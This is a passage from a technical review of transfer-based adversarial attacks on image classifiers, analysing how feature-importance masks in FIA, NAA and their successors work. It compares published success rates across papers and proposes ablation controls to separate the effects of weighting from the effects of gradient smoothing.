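Whether a saturated feature deserves any weight in an attack is less clear. Suppose the pixel limit lets the attacker lower $x$ only from 2 to 1.9. Then $h_1$ falls from 2 to 1.8, which is still well above 1, and the surrogate's score changes only through $h_2$. Within this limit, the plain gradient correctly gives $h_1$ no weight. Giving it weight would help if the victim saturated later than the surrogate, for example at $h_1 = 2$, because the same change would then lower the victim's score. It could also help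 on the surrogate if the attack moved the feature much further than evenly darkening the image does. Saturation is therefore a plausible reason to use averaged gradients, but only testing attacks on other networks can show whether they work better.

### What the weights depend on

NAA's mask depends on the choice of baseline. In the worked example, the neuron $h_1$ is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so its true attribution is 1 with either point as the baseline. But with a baseline of 1, the average gradient is 0.5 instead of 0.75, which ranks $h_1$ below $h_2$. With a baseline of 3, the path stays in the flat region, so the weight is 0.

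Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a score near zero and carries no signal, and they note that either a black image or one of random noise would qualify. Lundstrom and colleagues list several alternatives, such as averaging over a black and a white image, or using training photographs. An array of zeros is mid-grey rather than black in networks where pixel values run from −1 to 1.

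Pixel attribution with a black baseline is known to give no credit to pixels that are already black, because $x_i - b_i = 0$, even when those pixels are part of the object being classified, such as a blackbird. NAA's mask partly avoids this problem because the factor that measures change from the baseline drops out of the objective. A neuron that responds to a black region can still have a large average gradient and therefore a large weight.

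Another limitation is that FIA uses only the correct class's logit. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the softmax probabilities nor the predicted class. A neuron that raises all 1,000 logits equally therefore does not affect the classification, yet its gradient for the correct class is positive, so FIA's mask would direct part of the pixel budget at it. Shrikumar and colleagues corrected for this in their digit experiment by subtracting a neuron's average contribution over all the classes, but Wang and colleagues do not do so in FIA.

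Even a mask without any of these errors would describe the surrogate's decision and not the victim's. Return to the two pixels, and suppose that both networks compute the same features, $r = x_1 + x_2$ and $u = 4(x_1 - x_2)$. The victim's score for the correct class is $r$, as before, but the surrogate's is $r + u$. The correct weights for the surrogate are 1 and 1, so the attacker minimises

$$r + u = 5x_1 - 3x_2$$

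by lowering the first pixel and raising the second, each by 0.1. The surrogate's score falls from 2 to 1.2, while the victim's remains at 2. The two networks have identical features in this layer, and the mask is exactly right for the network it came from. Averaging the gradients over masked or darkened copies would not help here either, because the surrogate's gradient is the same on all of them.

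## Experiments with weighted features

Every weighted attack computes its mask from the surrogate, so the attack must be tested on other networks to find out whether the mask helps. The papers that introduced these attacks describe nearly the same tests. Most use 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a limit of 16 on the change to each pixel, and ten steps with momentum, and they include new runs of older attacks for comparison. Several papers therefore give figures for the same attack on the same pair of networks, and these figures sometimes differ by as much as the gains that the papers report.

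### FIA against unweighted attacks

Wang and colleagues, who invented FIA, made adversarial versions of the 1,000 images from the 2017 NIPS competition on four surrogates (Inception-v3, Inception-ResNet-v2, ResNet-152 and VGG-16). They tested these images on seven normally trained and five adversarially trained networks. All the feature-level attacks targeted the same middle layer of a given surrogate, such as the Mixed_5b block in Inception-v3 or the last convolutional layer of the third block in VGG-16.

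The other attacks in the comparison included DIM and PIDIM, which combines DIM's random resizing with a technique for spreading each change over a small patch of pixels. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.6 | 38.8 | 29.7 | 38.6 |
| DIM | 64.6 | 59.6 | 36.3 | 47.6 |
| PIDIM | 70.5 | 66.4 | 56.3 | 57.7 |
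| NRDM | 60.3 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 38.5 |
| FDA | 42.4 | 36.4 | 25.5 | 31.5 |
| FIA | 83.5 | 80.6 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| FIA with PIDIM | 87.8 | 85.7 | 74.4 | 82.4 |

FIA beat both unweighted attacks by a wide margin on every victim. But it computes 30 gradients for its mask before its first step, so it requires four times as much computation as an attack with ten steps. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the other attacks 40 steps. They note that attacks without a mask tend to get worse with more steps because they overfit to the surrogate. On Inception-v4, MI-FGSM did get worse, falling to 37.3%, but four of the six other attacks improved. NRDM rose to 74.8%, which cut FIA's lead over it from 23 points to 9. On ResNet-152, the extra steps did not help NRDM, and FIA stayed 33 points ahead.

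NRDM's success rate on the surrogate also rose, from 90.2% to 96.9%. So many of its failures on the surrogate came from stopping too early, and effort wasted on irrelevant features can explain at most the remaining failures.

NRDM did even better in the original tests by Naseer and colleagues, who ran it for longer and with larger steps. The table compares their results with those of Wang and colleagues, all with VGG-16 as the surrogate.

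| Victim | NRDM, 10 small steps (Wang) | NRDM, up to 100 large steps (Naseer) | FIA (Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 73.6 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 72.8 | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 57.1 | 86.4 | 92.3 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | – | 72.3 | 87.8 |
| Inception-v3, ens3 | – | 45.8 | 85.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ens | – | 24.7 | 70.8 |

Comparing figures across papers is risky, but the two papers' results for MI-FGSM on the three normally trained victims agree to within three points. A thorough run of NRDM therefore seems likely to come within a few points of FIA on these victims. On the ens3 network, however, FIA was 40 points ahead. Wang and colleagues left NRDM and FDA out of their table for adversarially trained victims because both had performed badly.

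FIA's weights come from the correct class's logit, so they supply some of the information about class boundaries that Naseer and colleagues thought NRDM lacked. This would explain FIA's lead on such victim models even if filtering out irrelevant neurons played no part.

These experiments can show that FIA beats the other attacks under its inventors' chosen settings, but not that ignoring irrelevant features is the reason, because FIA also differs from NRDM in other ways. In particular, FIA pushes each neuron in a specific direction, while NRDM's objective counts movement in either direction. An attack that moved every neuron in the harmful direction but weighted them all equally might achieve much of the same gain.

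Wang and colleagues offer heat maps as more direct evidence. These maps show which parts of an image support the correct class in a given network. On images from the older attacks, the surrogate's map moved away from the object, but the maps of other networks mostly returned to it. On FIA's images, the other networks' maps also moved to the background. The maps illustrate the success rates more than they explain them, because the same shift can be expected from any attack that succeeds on those networks. If a network no longer classifies an image as a dog, the image probably contains little that supports that class in the network.

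The settings probably favoured FIA somewhat. Wang and colleagues tried several middle layers, kept the one that worked best, and then ran NRDM and FDA on the same layer. They also tuned the share of blacked-out pixels on four victim models that appear in their main tables.

An attack without weighting could also mislead adversarially trained victims. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA misled the ens3 network on 43.9% of images. PITIDIM, which extends PIDIM by making the attack less sensitive to small shifts of the image, reached 43.1% without any mask. It beat FIA by 5 and 8 points on the other two victims with ensemble adversarial training. Combining the two attacks raised the success rate on ens3 to 62.5%. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, however, adding PITIDIM to FIA lowered the success rate on ens3 from 85.6% to 77.3%.

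### NAA and adversarially trained victims

Zhang and colleagues tested NAA with four surrogates. These are their results for FIA and NAA with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

| Victim | FIA | NAA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 1.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 79.1 | 82.4 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 5.5 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 53.3 | 61.5 | 8.2 |
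| Inception-v3, ens3 | 36.1 | 50.5 | 14.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, ens | 20.0 | 31.5 | 11.5 |

Over all four surrogates, NAA beat FIA by an average of 10.6 points on adversarially trained victim networks and 2.9 points on normally trained ones. The gain on Inception-v4 was 18 images out of 1,000.

FIA and NAA differ only in the altered copies they use to compute the weights, so this comparison is easier to interpret than the one between FIA and NRDM. The result suggests that darkened copies give better weights than copies with blacked-out pixels, at least on these surrogates. Because both attacks use weights, the comparison doesn't measure how much weighting itself contributes.

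Part of the gain on adversarially trained victims seems to come from how Zhang and colleagues ran FIA. They measured 36.1% on ens3, while FIA's inventors reported 43.9%. Jin and colleagues later ran both attacks while testing their own, as did Yang, Liu and Ming (2025) in *SMP-Attack*. All the figures below are for images made on Inception-v3.

| Tested by | FIA on Inception-v4 | NAA on Inception-v4 | FIA on ens3 | NAA on ens3 |
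|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 83.5 | – | 43.9 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 83.2 | 85.0 | 36.1 | 50.5 |
| Jin and colleagues | 79.1 | 83.0 | 43.1 | 49.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | 83.5 | 84.3 | 43.5 | 50.1 |

The reported results for FIA probably differ because of the share of pixels it blacks out, which its inventors lowered from 30% to 10% for adversarially trained victims. Zhang and colleagues' results match the inventors' on Inception-v4 but fall short on ens3, as would happen if they had used 30% for every victim. Jin and colleagues' results match on ens3 but fall short on Inception-v4, as would happen if they had used 10% for every victim. The same pattern appears with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, where Jin and colleagues' figures for FIA are within about a point of the inventors' on all five adversarially trained victims.

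Yang and colleagues appear to have switched the share as the inventors did. In their figures for Inception-v3, NAA beat FIA by an average of 2.9 points on the five normally trained victims and 7.5 points on the five adversarially trained ones. So the gain is mostly on adversarially trained victims, but it is smaller than Zhang and colleagues' table suggests. NAA also has the practical advantage of using the same mask for both kinds of victim.

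Zhang and colleagues cite the transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 as partial support for their claim that the independence assumption reduces overfitting. This is weak evidence, because NAA's lead over FIA on that transfer is one of the smallest in the table, and neither attack includes the covariance that the assumption removes.

They also combined the attacks with DIM and the patch technique, and report an average gain of 10.7 points over the other attacks. One figure in this average looks like a misprint. With Inception-v4 as the surrogate, NAA reaches 87.9% on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, compared with 60.7% for FIA. Jin and colleagues found 64.3% for NAA on the same pair.

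### Changing the copies, the path or the layers

Most successors to FIA and NAA keep the weighted sum and change how the attacker computes the weights. RPA removes square patches of several sizes instead of single pixels. Removing a whole patch changes the image more coherently than removing scattered pixels, so it may disturb surrogate-specific features that survive FIA's masking.

FMAA keeps updating the weights during the attack, with momentum, so that they stay accurate as the image moves away from the original. This makes the attack more like an ordinary attack on the surrogate's logit, which may bring back some of the overfitting.

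DANAA, the attack of Jin and colleagues, averages gradients along a curved path that starts at the photograph instead of a black image. They used the same layers as NAA, but took 15 steps of 1.07 instead of NAA's ten steps of 1.6. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DANAA raised the success rate from NAA's 83.0% to 86.8% on Inception-v4, and from 49.5% to 55.4% on ens3. Across all four surrogates, its success rate was on average 7.1 points higher than NAA's on adversarially trained victim models and 4.0 points higher on normally trained ones.

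It is unclear how much the curved path contributes to this. At each point on the path, Jin and colleagues move every pixel value by 0.0025 along the sign of the gradient, then add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. If both numbers are on the same scale, the noise is a hundred times larger than the step, so the path is mostly a random scatter around the photograph and the mask is close to an average gradient over noisy copies. They chose the two values by comparing success rates. More noise tended to help against normally trained victim models and less noise against adversarially trained ones, so the chosen noise level is a compromise.

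Jin and colleagues' table also shows that a re-run of someone else's attack can go badly wrong. With ResNet-v2-152 as the surrogate, they report that FDA misled the surrogate itself on only 26.2% of images and Inception-v4 on 9.2%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found 89.1% and 84.1%. The two papers agree closely on NRDM with the same surrogate, so the difference is probably due to a fault in one of the FDA runs, not to the choice of images.

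MFAA combines gradients from middle and deep layers. SMP-Attack, by Yang and colleagues, changes both the copies and the layers. It groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into irregular patches that tend to follow object edges, and drops patches of varying size and shape. It then takes one step at a shallow layer, typically the surrogate's first, followed by nine at the usual middle layer. Yang and colleagues expect the first step to pick up generic features that the middle layer misses.

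The supplement to *SMP-Attack* compares all of these attacks except FMAA on three surrogates. The table gives each attack's average success rate on the tested convolutional networks other than the surrogate, about half of which are adversarially trained. Most of the published averages for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 also include the surrogate.

| Attack | Source of the weights | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 |
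|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA | Random pixels dropped | 78.1 | 92.3 | 58.7 |
| RPA | Square patches dropped | 83.9 | 93.0 | 62.1 |
| MFAA | Middle and deep layers combined | 79.6 | 95.4 | 66.4 |
| SMP-Attack | Irregular patches, two stages | 86.8 | 95.7 | 68.2 |
| NAA | Darkened copies | 53.2 | 75.9 | 63.8 |
| DANAA | Noisy path | 50.0 | 73.6 | 67.4 |

NAA and DANAA beat FIA when Inception-v3 was the surrogate, but did far worse with the other two surrogates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NAA misled the ens3 network on 31.6% of images, compared with 70.6% for FIA. NAA's weights therefore outperform FIA's on adversarially trained victims only with some surrogates.

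NAA was also weaker on the surrogate itself, ResNet-50, where it failed on 7.6% of images, compared with 0.2% for FIA. Its weakness therefore begins before transfer. Gradients from very dark images may be less informative in these networks. Yang and colleagues may also have run NAA with an unsuitable baseline, such as grey instead of black. Zhang and colleagues' results cannot show whether either explanation is right, because they had tested NAA only on Inception networks and one ResNet of a slightly different design.

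The gains from the patch-based masks are more consistent. RPA beat FIA on all three surrogates, though by less than a percentage point on VGG-19, where FIA was already above 92%. SMP-Attack had the highest scores, leading the next-best attack by 2.9 points on ResNet-50 and by less than one point on the other two surrogates. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, however, SMP-Attack averaged 51.5% on the five adversarially trained victims, while DANAA averaged 55.5%.

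Yang and colleagues state that SMP-Attack has the highest average in every setting, but their figures contain exceptions. For example, when they added DIM and the patch technique to all the attacks, MFAA averaged 96.6% from VGG-19 and SMP-Attack averaged 95.8%.

SMP-Attack's lead also reflects factors other than the quality of its mask. Yang and colleagues added its extra step at a shallow layer to FIA, RPA and NAA, which improved them too. The two-stage version of SMP-Attack also took 11.25 seconds per image, about four times as long as FIA's 2.74 seconds, and the success rates are not adjusted for this difference in time.

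Other recent work uses weights outside these families. Luo and colleagues (2025) note that earlier masks come from masked or dimmed copies of the image, and they change the image's frequencies instead. *TESSER* (2025) attacks vision transformers by scaling the surrogate's gradients by the importance of each token, the list of numbers that represents one patch of the image. It estimates importance from the intermediate activations, which is closer to FDA's shortcut than to FIA's use of gradients. One reason for using activations is that earlier studies found that tokens with large activations tend to matter for the content of the picture.

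### Integrated gradients applied to pixels

Several attacks use integrated gradients without weighting any neurons. Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, compute each pixel's share of the correct class's logit and move the pixel against the sign of that share:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\mathrm{IG}(x_t)\right)$$

With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - b_i$ is never negative, so the attribution's sign depends only on the average gradient over darkened copies of the image. NAA also averages gradients over darkened copies, but it does this only once and only back to a middle layer. This attack, TAIG, computes the gradients back to the pixels and recomputes them at every step. Each step therefore uses gradients that pass through all of the surrogate's later layers, and the averaging smooths an ordinary attack on the output.

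Huang and Kong tested two versions of TAIG with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, on 5,000 images that every network in the study classified correctly. With the change to each pixel limited to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 out of 255), the version with a straight path misled five other networks on an average of 52.1% of images. Adding random noise to the points on the path raised this to 79.8%. LinBP, an attack that skips some of the surrogate's nonlinear steps when it computes gradients, reached 75.3%. The benefit of noise in TAIG makes it more plausible that noise also accounts for much of DANAA's gain over NAA. At this limit, TAIG takes 50 steps of 30 gradients each, or 1,500 gradients per image, while NAA needs about 40.

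MIG adds momentum to this approach, and *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends it with an attack called MuMoDIG. MuMoDIG follows several paths, each ending at the image or at a randomly resized or shifted copy of it. It uses baselines in which no pixel is brighter than the same pixel in the image at the end of the path, because a brighter baseline would reverse the sign of the update. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, MuMoDIG averaged 73.9% over seven other networks and five defences, compared with 50.8% for MIG. In a separate comparison on four convolutional networks, apparently including the surrogate, MuMoDIG averaged 92.5% and NAA 73.2%.

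Ren and colleagues also measured which part of the method helps most. Their starting version misled other networks on 59.2% of images. Raising the number of points on each path from 1 to 50 increased this to 67.9%, while using 50 transformed copies instead increased it to 82.8%. When they allowed only six altered images per step, the attack worked best with six transformed copies and a single point on each path. The best version under this limit therefore has no sum along the path and barely uses integrated gradients.

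## Ablations and rival designs that test what the weights contribute

The results for MuMoDIG suggest that averaging gradients over altered copies of an image can improve transfer without weighting any neurons. FIA and NAA also average 30 gradients each. Their masks may help because they direct the attack away from features that do not affect the classification, but they may also help because averaging smooths the gradient, which would make almost any attack depend less on the surrogate's peculiarities.

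The two explanations are hard to separate. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the altered copies. Apart from a scaling constant, FIA's first step follows

$$\left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}(x)\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_h F(x_n).$$

An attack with no mask could average the logit's gradient all the way back to the pixels of the same copies:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}(x_n)\right)^{\top} \nabla_h F(x_n)$$

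At the first step, both attacks use the same gradients from the upper layers and differ only in whether the attacker computes the lower layers' derivatives on the clean image or on the copies. They diverge further after that, because only FIA keeps its average fixed.

### Ablations of FIA

Wang and colleagues, who introduced FIA, ran an ablation that changed only the objective. They compared the plain feature distance $\sum_j |h_j(x') - h_j(x)|$, a sum weighted by the gradient at the clean image, and a sum weighted by the aggregate gradient. The aggregate gradient performed best by a large margin in every case.

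Plain distance differs from the other two objectives in both weighting and direction, so its worse performance is only weak evidence about filtering. Comparing the two gradient objectives is more useful. Both push each neuron in a definite direction and weight it by its effect on the surrogate's logit, so the averaged gradient's advantage must come from something beyond relevance at the clean image. Averaging could correct errors in the estimated relevance or smooth the attack.

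They also varied the share of blacked-out pixels from 10% to 50% and the number of copies from 5 to 40, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and four victims. The best share was 20% to 30% against the two normally trained victims and about 10% against the two adversarially trained ones. At 50%, success fell sharply, which they attribute to the loss of the image's structure. More copies generally helped, but with diminishing gains, which both explanations predict. Averaging independent errors would produce such gains, since the typical error falls to 45% of its original size with 5 copies, 18% with 30 and 16% with 40.

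### Ablations of NAA

Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit from using more points on NAA's path, and chose 30 to limit computation. They computed the average gradient following SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies of an image with random noise added. If their program also added noise, NAA's lead over FIA cannot be attributed to the darkened copies alone.

Other ablations varied the balance between positive and negative features and the functions $f_p$ and $f_n$ in NAA's objective. Transfer was better when positive and negative features counted equally ($\gamma = 1$) than when $\gamma$ was smaller or larger. Raising the features that count against the correct class therefore seems to help, as expected from the criticism of unweighted distance.

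They tried every combination of five functions for $f_p$ and $f_n$: logarithm, square root, linear, square and exponential. Using linear functions for both gave the best average. They conclude that attributions of every size matter equally, but a linear objective still weights each neuron by its average gradient $w_j$, so a neuron with twice the gradient counts twice as much.

Differentiating each of the other objectives gives its effective weight. Here $d_j = h_j(x') - h_j(b)$ is the neuron's change from the baseline image, and we use the same function for positive and negative attributions.

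| Function | Effective weight of neuron $j$ |
|---|---|
| Logarithm | $\mathrm{sign}(w_j) \,/\, \lvert d_j \rvert$ |
| Square root | $\mathrm{sign}(w_j) \sqrt{\lvert w_j \rvert} \,/\, (2\sqrt{\lvert d_j \rvert})$ |
| Linear | $w_j$ |
| Square | $2 \, w_j \lvert w_j \rvert \lvert d_j \rvert$ |

The logarithm removes the size of the average gradient and keeps only its sign. The square exaggerates differences in size. The linear version beat both, which suggests that the sizes of the weights carry useful information and that concentrating further on the strongest neurons does not help. This evidence is indirect, because every function except the linear one also changes the weights according to $d_j$. A plain logarithm is also undefined for a neuron with zero attribution, so the program must have handled such neurons specially, and the logarithm's result depends on how it did so.

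The exponential probably tested very little. The attacked layer of Inception-v3 has 313,600 neurons, whose true attributions add up to roughly the output. For an output logit of 10, the average attribution would be about 0.00003. The slope of the exponential is almost exactly 1 at such values, so the objective would be nearly linear unless the attributions were rescaled first.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

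Four controls would keep most of a weighted attack and remove one property of its mask.

| Control | What stays the same | What the control removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the weights among neurons | The exact set of weights | The link between a weight and its neuron |
| Draw random weights from the same distribution | The weights' typical size and spread | All information from the surrogate's gradients |
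| Keep the signs and make all sizes equal | The direction for each neuron | Filtering by strength |
| Take the mask from the victim | The objective and the pixel steps | Errors from using the surrogate's upper layers |

Suppose the attacker could move the features freely by a fixed distance, and that the victim's score depended on them through weights $v$. Moving them in the direction $-w$ would achieve a fraction

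$$\cos(w, v) = \frac{w \cdot v}{\|w\|_2 \, \|v\|_2}$$

of the largest possible fall in the score. Random weights centred on zero would typically give a cosine of about 1/448 in a layer with 200,704 neurons, so they would have almost no directed effect. If an attack with shuffled or random weights still transferred well, it would have to be through general disruption of the features.

A partial shuffle could exchange weights only between channels at the same position. This would keep the mask's outline of the object but lose the information about which features matter there. If transfer barely changed, the mask would be helping mainly by locating the object.

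The signs-only control would show how much there is to filter. If the correct weights followed a normal distribution, the cosine between them and their signs would be about 0.80, so ignoring their sizes would reduce the effect by about a fifth. If 1% of the neurons carried all the weight in equal shares and the rest had random signs, the cosine would be about 0.1. These figures are only a guide, because the pixel limit restricts which changes are possible in a real network.

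A control for smoothing would average the same number of gradients with respect to the pixels, as in the second formula above, and give both attacks equal computation. The published ablations of FIA and NAA include neither this comparison nor the four controls in the table, although NAA's logarithm is close to the signs-only version.

In their benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, Wang and colleagues call FIA's weights crucial to transfer and point out that RPA and FMAA refine the weighting and beat FIA. But RPA also changes the copies it averages over, and FMAA recomputes its weights during the attack, so comparing the complete attacks cannot show which change produced the gain.

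### Borrowing gradients from the victim

A mask from the victim is hard to test because neurons in separately trained networks do not correspond. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran a related experiment on ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, each consisting of a surrogate and a victim.

They split the surrogate's gradient above the chosen layer into two parts that depend on the image. The first is the pattern of active neurons, which matters because a neuron set to zero passes no gradient back. The second is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the logits, which equals $p - y$, where $p$ lists the class probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. At each step of I-FGSM, they replaced one or both parts with the victim's values.

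Replacing either part greatly improved transfer. The logit gradient helped more in the early steps, and the activation pattern helped slightly more at the end. Differences above the feature layer evidently matter, which supports the concern that a mask that is right for the surrogate can be wrong for the victim. The experiment does not test a mask directly, because I-FGSM recomputes its gradients at every step.

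They also found that the gradients of the two networks become less alike as the attack proceeds. I-FGSM optimises the image against the surrogate, so the surrogate's probabilities are likely to become wrong before the victim's do. The gradient then reflects a mistake that the victim has not made. This suggests a third explanation for why masks succeed. FIA and NAA compute their weights before changing the image, so they never use the upper layers' gradients on an image that already fools the surrogate.

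Li and colleagues interpret NAA as roughly replacing the gradient at the altered features with the gradient at the clean ones. But freezing the weights cannot be the whole explanation, because in FIA's ablation the mask from the clean image was frozen too, and it performed worse than the averaged mask.

### Learning the weights from a first attack

Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack (YAILA) estimates its weights without differentiating the logit with respect to the features. The attacker runs an ordinary attack and records the change in features $\Delta_t = h(x_t) - h(x)$ and the classification loss $J_t$ at each step. A linear regression then looks for weights $w$ that predict the loss from the feature change, and a second attack maximises the predicted loss:

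$$w \cdot \Delta_t \approx J_t, \qquad \max_{x'} \; w \cdot \left(h(x') - h(x)\right)$$

ILA used only the feature change at the end of the first attack, so an irrelevant feature could receive a large weight just because it had changed. The two-pixel example, with $r = x_1 + x_2$ relevant and $u = 4(x_1 - x_2)$ irrelevant, shows how more observations can correct this. Lowering the second pixel by 0.1 changes $(r, u)$ by $(-0.1, 0.4)$, and lowering the first by the same amount changes it by $(-0.1, -0.4)$. Either change reduces the score by 0.1, so if the loss is the fall in the score, it is 0.1 in both cases. The only weights that fit both observations are $-1$ for $r$ and 0 for $u$, which are correct.

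A real feature map has far more neurons than a first attack has steps, so many sets of weights fit the observations perfectly. Methods that prefer small weights produce weights that are a combination of the recorded feature changes, so they can only give weight to directions in which the first attack moved the features. An irrelevant feature that always changed with a relevant one would still receive weight.

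Li and colleagues compared a later version, ILA++, with NAA, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Across 13 ImageNet victim models, ILA++ caused misclassification on 47.0% of images on average, and NAA on 46.4%. NAA did better on ResNet-152 (58.8% against 55.6%), while ILA++ did better on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network (30.3% against 19.9%). NAA's neuron attribution is therefore not essential to this level of transfer, since weights learned from a record of feature changes can work about as well as averaged gradients.

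### Mixing clean features back in

Li and colleagues propose intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD), an attack with no fixed mask. They noticed that when ILA maximises the feature change along a chosen direction, the features also move in other directions. On CIFAR-10, ILA's feature change had a cosine of about 0.90 with the intended direction, yet it damaged the victim model's prediction less than a smaller change exactly along that direction.

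This concern also applies to FIA and NAA, since a weighted sum rewards movement in one direction without penalising movement in others. Changing a neuron with zero weight does not change the objective, but it may alter how later layers respond to neurons with nonzero weight.

ILPD keeps the classification loss but shrinks the change in features before passing it to the upper layers:

$$\max_{x'} \; J\left(g\left((1-\rho)\,h(x) + \rho\,h(x')\right), y\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

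The main experiments use $\rho$ between 0.1 and 0.5, and $\rho = 1$ gives an ordinary attack. The attacker looks for an image that still has a large effect on the loss after most of its feature change is removed, but the victim receives the image with the full change. Because the mixed features stay close to the clean ones, the surrogate's predictions stay closer to those of a victim that the image has not yet misled.

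The table shows average success rates from Li and colleagues' tests, which used 100 steps and limits of 8/255 on ImageNet and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. TAIG is the version with noise.

| Attack | ImageNet, 13 victims | CIFAR-10, 7 victims |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.4 | 48.6 |
| DIM | 46.9 | 53.5 |
| TAIG | 43.9 | 50.3 |
| NAA | 46.4 | 54.1 |
| ILA++ | 47.0 | 58.9 |
| ILPD | 57.1 | 62.8 |

DIM, which has no mask, came within a point of NAA on both collections. With 100 steps, DIM can use up to 100 randomly resized versions of each image, far more than it had in the FIA paper's experiments. DIM's close match with NAA favours the smoothing explanation, although two attacks with the same average score may work for different reasons. TAIG, which averages gradients with respect to the pixels, did somewhat worse than NAA, so averaging alone does not guarantee the same result.

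Mixing accounts for only part of ILPD's large lead. Li and colleagues also added random noise to the image at every step, because NAA and ILA++ use random alterations too. The I-FGSM baseline had no such noise.

The choice of layer mattered less than a theory based on shared middle-layer features would predict. On ImageNet, ILPD averaged more than 53% at each of the first eleven positions tested in ResNet-50. Even the first layer gave 53.1%, higher than any rival in the table. If that layer were purely linear, mixing its features would be the same as shrinking the pixel changes before computing the gradient. Much of ILPD's gain may therefore come from computing gradients near the clean image, with some help from noise, rather than from features specific to a middle layer.

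### Moving away from the clean image

Another attack, BFA, makes nearly the opposite choice, on the premise that a mask from the clean image emphasises features peculiar to the surrogate. The attacker runs an ordinary attack on the surrogate and computes the weights on the partly altered images produced along the way. The ordinary attack should already have damaged the surrogate-specific features, so the gradients on these images should give more weight to the features that remain. According to Wang and colleagues' benchmark, BFA also changes FIA's objective to distinguish positive from negative features.

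ILPD and BFA both beat FIA and NAA in that benchmark, although ILPD computes the gradient closer to the clean features and BFA computes it further from the clean image. Both results could hold if BFA benefits from combining gradients at several images, which would again be a form of averaging. Varying only the images used to compute the weights, from clean to fully adversarial, could test BFA's premise.

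Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, object to a different property of the mask. Liu and colleagues argue that existing feature-level attacks are essentially equivalent to changing the features in a single step. The weighted sum shows why this is plausible. Its gradient with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_h \sum_j w_j h_j = w,$$

which is the same at every step. However many times the attacker updates the pixels, the objective keeps asking for the same direction in feature space, even if the features that matter have changed.

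P2FA instead changes the features several times, guided by their importance, and then searches for pixels that produce the changed features. The search can only be approximate because there may be no image within the pixel limit with exactly those features. P2FA's high success rates in the benchmark suggest that a fixed direction can limit an attack's success, but they do not isolate that cause because P2FA also replaces the usual pixel search with a search for matching features.

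### Noise and mixing without a mask

If smoothing is enough, randomly altering a surrogate's features should improve transfer without any estimate of relevance. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples by Feature Augmentation* with an attack called FAUG. It adds fresh random noise to one layer of the surrogate at each step and otherwise runs MI-FGSM on the classification loss. Momentum accumulates the gradients over the ten steps, so part of the noise cancels. Like MI-FGSM, FAUG computes one gradient per step.

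These are average success rates on the seven networks other than the surrogate:

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | FAUG |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 57.7 | 67.5 |
| VGG-19 | 44.1 | 55.1 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 45.2 | 47.9 |

On ResNet-50, normally distributed noise gave an average success rate of 61.9% and uniform noise 61.2%, while setting random activations to zero gave only 56.2%. The choice of layer mattered more than the kind of noise. The first convolutional layer was the best of the six tested, and adding noise after the pooling step that follows it lowered the average to 46.6%, below MI-FGSM without noise. When Wang and colleagues added feature noise to four stronger attacks, it raised their success by only 2.0 points on average. Those attacks already smooth or vary their gradients, so the benefits may overlap.

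Feature mixing has produced larger gains in targeted attacks. Clean feature mixup (CFM) blends stored features of unaltered images into the surrogate's layers during the attack. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (Liang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared CFM with the same attack without mixing, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. With CFM, five transformer-based victim models predicted the target class 21.8% of the time on average, up from 5.7%, while the time per image rose only from 1.23 to 1.39 seconds. The paper's own method, feature tuning mixup (FTM), also learns small feature changes that disrupt the surrogate, and it raised the average to 26.7%.

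Too much disruption makes the attack fail, because the surrogate must still recognise objects well enough for its gradients to be useful. At the strongest mixing setting, the surrogate classified only 3.8% of clean images correctly, and the attack's success fell to nearly zero.

FAUG and CFM show that feature-level changes can improve transfer without a mask that selects relevant neurons, but they do not rule out that adding such a mask would help. Wang and colleagues did not compare FAUG with FIA or NAA, and Liang and colleagues studied only targeted attacks, which are much harder than the untargeted attacks used to test most masks.

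### Doubts about attribution maps

An attribution map can look convincing without reflecting what a network has learned. A common sanity check replaces the trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map. If the map still outlines the object, the outline comes from the picture or the network's architecture, not from training.

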